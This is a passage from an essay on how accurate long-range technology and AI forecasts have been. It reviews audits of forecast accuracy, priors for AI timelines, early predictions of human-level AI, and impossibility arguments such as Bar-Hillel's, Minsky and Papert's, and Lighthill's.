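Kott and Perconti (2018), two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, found the highest hit rate. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources, most of them from the 1990s and one a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1 in 2018, and the average was 0.76. A forecast earned full marks if, by 2020, anyone in any developed country had tested a finished prototype, put the system on sale or begun to use it, even as an experiment. It could earn full marks even if armies had not adopted the system widely and it had made no difference in a war.

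Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices made forecasts easier to count as correct, and some made them harder. They left out statements too vague to assess, but they also removed caveats, so "possible by 2020 if the research goes well" became "available by 2020". Their list also contains near-opposites. One forecast was that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry a laser weapon, and another was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. One of the two has a good chance of being right whatever happens. The most serious gap, as they say, is that they did not count new technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, which matters because a surprise can harm an army as much as a false alarm.

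They found the same difference between fields as Albright did. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and forecasts about guns, armour, vehicles and other physical technologies averaged 0.65.

Other audits have required a technology to arrive on time. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored about 300 forecasts, and counted one as successful only if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time. Kott and Perconti note that their 76% is far higher than this 14%, but they would count a technology that came fifteen years early as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues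 would not.

Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods and found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. A later audit by one of the same researchers does not support their inference that expert judgement is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

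Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Overall, 35% of the forecasts succeeded, and 37% of those about technology did. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded most often (48%), followed by those based on qualitative trends (41%), models (38%), scenarios (30%) and expert opinion (16%). About a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all by the time of the audit, compared with about two-thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends.

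All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single survey, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran at the RAND Corporation in 1964. The 16% therefore mostly reflects that survey, and is less damning for experts in general than it looks. Some of the survey's items were also odd. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. But she tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better. Trends, models and scenarios were comfortably above 21%, while experts were slightly below it. However, the 21% figure assumes that every event happens within a 59-year period. If only a third of the events ever happen, a random date succeeds about 7% of the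 time, and the experts of 1964 seem better than guesswork.

Mullins found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often (36%) as ten-year forecasts (34%), but the 30% rule allowed the longer forecasts a larger error. It gives a thirty-year forecast a window of eighteen years and a ten-year forecast a window of six. Similar success rates under this rule mean that the dates became less precise as the forecasts grew longer, so the result conflicts less with Fye and colleagues than it seems to.

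| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length of its date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% |
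| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | The system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Kahn and Wiener's book was also one of Mullins's 16 documents. Of the 32 forecasts that her team could check, 12 (38%) succeeded under the 30% rule.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared experts with outsiders, which none of these later audits does. It examined predictions that Americans made in those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. People were also worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. These results support scepticism about credentials, but they don't favour first-principles forecasters, because Wise compared people with and without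 expertise, not methods of reasoning. The "quantitative" forecasts that did well in the later audits were mostly trend extrapolations, and no audit has yet scored first-principles forecasts as a separate group.

### Writers, hyped technologies and sudden jumps

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, wanted a sample closer to today's AI forecasters: people who had thought hard about large technological changes and had not become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb used only their non-fiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, gives Arb's verdict that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky adds that people who forecast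 AI today have done far more work than these writers did, including surveys, long reports and calibration practice. He also admits that there is plenty of room to dispute how Arb scored particular predictions. The exercise is decent evidence against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but it shows little beyond that.

Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, scored a different set of people, and his results show that a hit rate can mean little. He found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score, and the clearer ones often picked out as important trends that were about to stop. The programmer Steve Yegge, who knew his industry well, was right half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, largely by taking the other side of bad bets and making very conservative predictions. Betting against bold claims is a good way to win bets, but someone who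 always does it will miss any bold claim that comes true.

Lists of hyped technologies suggest a lower success rate. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), the economist Jeffrey Funk compared lists of breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* published in the early 2000s with the markets those technologies later had. Most of the markets stayed small, and the lists had missed products whose markets became enormous, such as smartphones. Funk thinks the magazine paid too much attention to new science and too little to products that engineers could build from steadily improving electronics. His test was commercial success, which a technology can fail even if it works well in a laboratory.

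Anyone who forecasts by extrapolation will miss a sudden jump ahead of the trend, so how often such jumps happen matters. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* studied 38 technology trends and measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record has been rising by one unit a year and somebody raises it by fifty units at once, that is a fifty-year jump. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years.

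Many of these jumps depend on how one draws the earlier trend through a few scattered points. Grace (2020), who led the work, counted only ten events that were clearly jumps of more than a century ahead of the trend, and five that were clearly jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed less clearly from the best guess at the trend. Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure chosen. The first atomic bombs were a very large jump in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but it is far from clear that they were a jump in energy per dollar.

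About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one clear jump of a century or more. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes this figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general. Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked at 50 technologies and judged that 12 had made a big jump. He suggests assuming that a third of those jumps were as large and clear as the ones AI Impacts counted, which would make the rate 8%. Both rates cover a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump in any particular decade is lower.

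### The reference-class problem

The rate at which claims of high-impact technology come true depends on which forecasts we count as similar. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive within 25 years is a forecast about computers, and about 80% of those came true in Albright's audit. It is also a technology forecast with a date more than ten years away, and 14% of those came true in the audit by Fye and colleagues. We could just as accurately group it with forecasts about hyped technologies, or about things that nobody has built before. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*. A narrower class would be more relevant but contain fewer cases, and the narrowest class, forecasts of human-level AI, contains only failures and forecasts that haven't come due.

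The most careful attempt to estimate a number is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year since the field began in 1956 as one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success, so every year of failure is evidence that the chance is low.

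The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success at the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). The rule starts at 50% for the very first attempt, which is absurd for AGI in 1957. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success at the first attempt, *f*, and the rule becomes

$$P(\text{success in the next year after } n \text{ failed years}) = \frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

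Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next *m* years gives a simple result:

$$P(\text{no success in the next } m \text{ years}) = \frac{1/f + n - 1}{1/f + n + m - 1}$$

Suppose *f* is 1/300. There had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, and there are 16 more to the end of 2036. The chance of no AGI by then is (300 + 64 − 1)/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 363/379, so the chance of AGI is 4%. That chance is 9% if *f* is 1/100, 1.5% if *f* is 1/1000, and 20% if *f* is Laplace's 1/2.

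The answer depends mostly on *f*, and choosing *f* again requires a reference class. Davidson considers several, including technologies that an established field was seriously trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He also counts attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computing instead of by years. Both have grown fast, so this puts more of the attempts in the recent past and near future, which raises the estimate. Davidson's central estimate is about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices give 1% to 18%.

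A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the method useless because there was no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. One can answer that this chance, *f*, just records how sceptical one would have been at the start. That is a fair defence, but it means that the result still depends on a judgement, which the formula only organises. The method also deliberately leaves out everything that has happened in AI since 1956, except that nobody has built AGI. Davidson offers the result as a starting point, to be updated with other evidence such as the performance of current systems.

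### Adding a theory and an expert opinion

We can do this updating with Bayes' rule, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of bold technological claims of some kind are true. A theorist checks whether each claim is consistent with known physics and rough estimates of the quantities involved. Suppose 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass this check.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A true claim is four times as likely to pass as a false one, so passing multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 19, a probability of 17%.

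Then the experts dismiss the claim. Suppose that they dismiss 90% of false claims but also 50% of true ones. Their dismissal multiplies the odds by 50/90, and the probability falls to about 10%:

$$\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.5}{0.9} = \frac{20}{171}, \qquad \frac{20}{171+20}\approx 10\%$$

Despite the experts' doubts, the claim is now twice as likely as it was at the start, but it is still probably false. A theorist who said "I checked it and it works" and an expert who said "it almost certainly won't happen" could both cite this probability in their defence.

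| Change to a single input | Final probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| 1% of such claims are true, not 5% | 2% |
| 20% of such claims are true, not 5% | 36% |
| 5% of false claims pass the check, not 20% | 32% |
| 40% of false claims pass the check, not 20% | 6% |
| All true claims pass the check, not 80% | 13% |
| Experts dismiss 10% of true claims, not 50% | 2% |
| Experts dismiss 90% of true claims, not 50% | 17% |
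| Experts dismiss 99% of false claims, not 90% | 10% |

The starting rate matters most, because it could plausibly be almost anything, depending on the reference class. The share of false claims that pass the theoretical check matters second most. A theorist who wants to be believed should therefore worry more about how many false claims would pass than about whether true ones would. Szilard's false claim that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction passed a check of this kind because the check used a wrong figure for the mass of helium.

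How much an expert's dismissal counts against a claim depends mostly on how often experts dismiss claims that turn out to be true. It hardly matters whether they dismiss 90% or 99% of the false ones. If they dismiss nearly every bold claim, true or false, their dismissal is almost no evidence, but their approval would be strong evidence. In this example they approve 50% of true claims and only 10% of false ones, so approval would have raised the probability from 17% to 51%.

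The calculation also assumes that the experts would dismiss the same share of claims whether or not the claims had passed the check. That assumption can be wrong in either direction. A dismissal by experts who haven't read the theorist's argument is weaker evidence than one by experts who read it and found a mistake. If they found a mistake, the claim should not have passed the check. Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI, so the example can show which facts to look for but can't give a probability.

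### Whether such numbers are any use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasting fails for the most extreme AI outcomes. Their essay for Normal Tech is about the probability that AI causes human extinction. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, but they add that governments can't prepare for everything and put little effort into preparing for alien invasions, for example. Anyone who wants governments to act on a probability should be able to say where it came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources.

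Either the frequency of similar events or a well-tested theory could support a forecast, but they think that forecasts of extinction by AI have neither. That leaves subjective judgement, and they argue that putting a number on a hunch makes it look like a measurement without making it more reliable. They do not conclude that the risk is zero. They advise governments to prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

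Critics reply that nobody can avoid estimating. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of £1 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above one in a thousand. An official who declines both to state a probability and to buy the precaution has acted as though the chance were lower. They add that someone who believes no estimate is reliable cannot be sure that the risk is small. An explicit number at least lets other people see the assumption and argue with it.

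This reply is correct, but it doesn't improve the estimates. If defensible estimates run from one in a million to one in ten, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the official still doesn't know whether to buy the precaution. The most useful thing to do with such a range is to check whether the decision changes within it. In this example, a precaution that costs £100 is worth buying at every estimate in the range, so the official can buy it without first settling which estimate is right. If the precaution costs £1 million, the decision depends on the estimate, and the official has to decide whose judgement to trust.

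Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much stronger for extinction than for ordinary forecasts of AI capabilities. Human extinction can have no track record, because no one would survive to consult it. But people have been predicting machine intelligence since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

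## Predictions of human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

The founders of AI research published predictions of when machines would become intelligent, and most of the predicted dates passed long ago without it happening. Critics often cite these forecasts to dismiss newer ones, so it matters what the founders predicted and where their reasoning went wrong.

### Turing's arithmetic

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people could program a computer to play so well that a typical interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes. This is a much lower bar than human-level AI. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete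 with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date.

His reasoning began with the brain. Estimates of its storage ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He preferred the low end and assumed that most of this held visual memories, so he thought 10<sup>9</sup> digits would be enough for the game. Engineers could already build a store of 10<sup>7</sup>. Computers were probably fast enough too, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working 300 days a year for fifty years would produce

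$$60 \times 50 \times 300 \times 1000 = 9 \times 10^{8}$$

digits, which is roughly the number he needed, provided that they never threw anything away.

The hardware part of this forecast held up well. By 2000, an ordinary personal computer's disk held far more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (125 megabytes). The date was wrong because nobody knew what the program should contain, and Turing had estimated only how long it would take to write out. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He also suggested that it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. Today's language models, which learn from examples, are closer to this than to a program written by sixty people. Language models met his standard in a published experiment in 2025, a quarter of a century late and with far more storage than he had allowed.

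Turing thought intelligent machines were possible, but Good (1962) recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that most scientists of the time denied it.

### Chess, theorems and the core of intelligence

By the late 1950s, the boldest forecasts came from people who were writing AI programs. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of an address Herbert Simon gave at a banquet in November 1957. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. They also predicted machines as versatile as the human mind, but gave no date.

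They based these forecasts on a handful of programs and on how quickly the field was moving. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), one program found mathematical proofs, another learned to tell the letters A and O apart, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several others could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one person recalls laughing at the chess forecast because "I knew too much about chess".

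No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, so the chess forecast was thirty years too early. Even a correct date would have been little help in predicting human-level AI. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the period in which the young researchers wrongly believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". IBM's Deep Blue, which won the 1997 match, searched through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing except play chess.

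Marvin Minsky, who helped to found MIT's AI laboratory, was more careful at first. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said in 1961, when he was 33. He died in 2016, but the forecast is hard to score because he said "may". In 1967 he wrote more boldly that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Like Simon, he pointed to existing programs, which played games, did abstract mathematics and handled some ordinary language. Like Turing, he thought that hardware was not the main obstacle. In 1961 he thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704, a computer about 2.9 million times slower than a 2015 Samsung phone, could match a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory.

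The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast of advanced AI several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that could take over the hardest problems of science. In 1965 he wrote that somebody would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he put the date at "c. 1994 ± 10", 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

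In his 1962 essay, Good estimated the machine's cost from first principles. He started from the cerebral cortex, which has about 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches that receive signals, and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. But he gave no calculation for his date of 1978, which he introduced with the words "for what it is worth". He also argued from evolution, but without estimating when anyone would build the mind of a small lizard, which he thought was the hard part. He said that he might be wrong, and that machines might turn out to be merely very useful for finding information.

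### Experts on both sides

The early history of AI is a poor test of whether theorists forecast better than experts, because the optimists were the leading experts. Simon and Newell wrote some of the first AI programs and later won computing's highest award. Turing had worked out what a general-purpose computer was before anyone built one. He and Good used basic quantities to estimate how big a machine they needed, but they had to rely on judgement to predict the date, as Simon and Minsky did.

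Some sceptics were experts too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together, and that such a machine might be very hard to invent. Two years later he expected "remarkable advances" from AI programs within ten or twenty years, but wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made the optimists' case to him.

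Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the subject at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might have shared their optimism. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 critique. He admits that he is guessing with hindsight. He also found that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no timeline. Researchers who expected slow progress may have seen little reason to write about it, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

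### What the optimists did not quite say

Writers have also exaggerated some of the early forecasts. The most quoted is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon was discussing which jobs people would still have in 1980, and that Simon expected them to keep work that involved handling rough surroundings, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems, or dealing with other people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

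The context weakens the quotation less than this suggests. Simon was using the economic idea of *comparative advantage*, by which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines can do every job. Suppose a machine does office work ten times as fast as a person and drives an excavator twice as fast. If machines are scarce, more work gets done when they are used in the office and people drive the excavators. So Simon could consistently believe both that people would still have jobs in 1980 and that machines could do all of them, though he was wrong about the machines on either reading.

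In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky making a still bolder forecast, that a machine with an average person's general intelligence would exist "in from three to eight years", but the quotation may have been invented. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways. Its author, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky may have said something like it, but a forecast he disowned shouldn't count as evidence about experts.

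Minsky later said that he and McCarthy had both thought at the time that intelligent machines would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest version of this estimate that Muehlhauser could find is McCarthy's "five to 500 years", from 1977, after the field had run into trouble. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. McCarthy may have become cautious only after he saw how hard the problem was.

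### A database of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

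Reducing each prediction to a single year required many judgement calls. For example, "within thirty years" could be treated as a range with a midpoint of fifteen years or as a deadline of thirty. The single years also don't show how unsure people were, and a survey of dozens of researchers counts as much as one journalist's guess. The data include Armstrong's own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he says he no longer stood by in 2012 (Armstrong, *AI timeline prediction data*).

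The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it, because only 12 of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for another joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

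That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date. In that column, "expert authority" meant that the forecast rested on unexplained expert opinion, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups.

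| Who made the forecast | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, with AGI researchers and futurists expecting AI soonest, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. But people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have led them into the field rather than come from what they learned there. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast of an earlier date was wrong, and these figures can't show which group was more accurate.

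Only 15 of the forecasts had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found it disturbing that most of these had put AI about as far in the future as the newer forecasts did. But a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date had passed, so the failed group over-represents old forecasts and those that predicted a short wait. The similarity is a reason to distrust the habit of predicting AI in "twenty years", but it doesn't show that the newer forecasts will fail.

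The sample is also narrower than it looks. Muehlhauser sorted a closely related collection of 65 forecasts by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups made about 70% of the forecasts. The people who assembled the collection worked with the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the 1990s circle. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

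### Does old hype discredit new forecasts?

The record of AI's founders partly supports the argument that, because AI was overhyped before, it is overhyped now. The founders understood the existing programs better than anyone but were wrong by decades, so the confidence of people who build AI is not enough to establish a date. They also assumed that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical intelligent machine, a mistake that a 1982 *Fortune* article called the "first-step fallacy". In 2020, Conversable Economist concluded that the optimism of 1957 does not prove later optimism wrong, but that experts excited by their field's advances may understate the difficulties.

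The stronger conclusion, that AI forecasts are always too early, needs several independent failures, and the record offers little more than one. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. The optimists of those years knew one another, worked on similar programs and shared the belief that the remaining programming would soon yield. If that belief was wrong, they would all be wrong together. Statisticians have a formula for how much such repetition is worth. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of the errors is *ρ*, their average is as informative as that of

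$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. Nobody has measured *ρ* for the early AI forecasts, but if it were 0.8, all 15 failed ones in the database would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth only about four.

The second AI boom, in the early 1980s, produced few failed forecasts of human-level AI, because most experts had stopped giving dates. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all calculated from trends in computing power. He thinks the boom was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, such as configuring orders for computers. Senior researchers warned in public that expectations were too high, and they introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984.

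A missed deadline is also weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Simon's forecasts would have failed whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. The 2012 forecasts that put it 16 to 25 years away have deadlines between 2028 and 2037.

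## Theoretical arguments that machines would fail

Several critics of AI's early optimists also argued from theory, to show what machines could not do. This should be easier than predicting a date, because a proof of impossibility doesn't require a forecast of funding or luck. But a proof applies only to machines that satisfy its premises. Most of the critics were right about the machines they had in mind, but people disagree about how far their arguments apply to other machines.

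### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a logician who worked on machine translation. His 1960 paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, describes a child called John who finds his lost toy box, and then gives the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and English speakers know at once that this one is a playpen.

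Bar-Hillel argued that a translator must choose the right sense of each word, and that in a sentence such as "The box was in the pen" this requires knowledge of the world, here the sizes of pens and boxes. He thought a computer could not have such knowledge. When colleagues asked why nobody could supply it, he replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts instead of storing them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

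Bar-Hillel argued that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right sense of "pen", but he ruled out high-quality, fully automatic translation only for "the foreseeable future". Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, saying that fully automatic translations would never approach the quality of those by qualified human translators. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of the critique.

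Bar-Hillel looked right for half a century. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no usable machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. According to a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, the US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects. Today's language models handle the pen sentence easily, and the 2025 findings of the field's main annual contest carried the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". A defender of Bar-Hillel can still say that his standard was the quality of a human translator with no human editing, and that clients still pay people to translate contracts and poems.

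His argument depended most on the premise that nobody could give a machine the encyclopedia. Neural networks learned the relevant knowledge without anyone writing one, from enormous amounts of text in which people mention boxes, playpens and what fits into what. Bar-Hillel had considered a similar idea, the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 suggestion that enough surrounding words would settle a word's meaning. He objected that this works only for intelligent readers, and he did not expect a machine to acquire much of such a reader's knowledge by processing text. His longer survey of the same year, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section against overestimating statistics and the "empirical approach", which is roughly the approach that succeeded.

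Claude Shannon started from nearly the same premise and made a better forecast. In 1963, as Muehlhauser records, he wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and that this step "may take some time and significant innovation".

### One layer or several

A perceptron is a simple neural network that runs many small tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight, and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold and no otherwise. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved exact limits on what such networks can do.

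The best-known limit concerns a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes only when they differ. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, it needs

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The two middle conditions imply that *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

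Minsky and Papert used similar reasoning to show that a perceptron whose tests each cover a small region cannot determine whether a drawing is all in one piece. They took a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No test covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total add up. If each change alone lifts the total above the threshold, both together lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

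These theorems are true, but many readers concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end, and funding for them soon almost disappeared. Minsky and Papert had no such theorem for networks with several layers, only what they called "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, describes this as the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, since they labelled it as intuition. In the same passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, they called confirming or rejecting the judgment an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

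A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers still needed a way for a network to learn such weights, and one became widely known in 1986. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses a network that learned the task after 2,232 training cycles. He concedes that *Perceptrons* misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field, and that there was "some hostility" behind the research. He also points out that more than half the book is about what perceptrons can do. According to Liu's guide to the book, Papert and Minsky added a prologue and an epilogue to the 1988 edition because they felt that people had missed its lesson.

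Minsky and Papert had each worked on perceptrons for years before they began to study the networks' limits, yet Papert recalled that it sometimes took years more to prove or disprove one of their intuitions. If they could not trust their intuitions about the simplest networks, their guess about larger ones deserved little weight.

Theorists have since proved comparable limits for transformers, the networks behind current language models. If standard conjectures about computation hold, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve certain step-by-step problems in a single pass. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that it can solve many more of them if it first writes out enough intermediate steps. Engineers got round this limit by changing the machine, as they had with perceptrons.

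### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. He spent two months on his survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). He traced the field's disappointments to one general cause, the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of ways to combine items grows very rapidly with the number of items.

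In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *d* moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 35<sup>*d*</sup> lines of play. That is about 1.8 billion for six moves and about 10<sup>123</sup> for a game of eighty. Faster computers barely help, because a machine 35 times as fast can look only one move further.

From this and the record so far, Lighthill inferred that programs would succeed only in narrow fields where people had supplied them with a great deal of knowledge. Handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and the best chess programs had reached only the level of an English county club player. He reported that people who studied the subject generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate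 beyond that.

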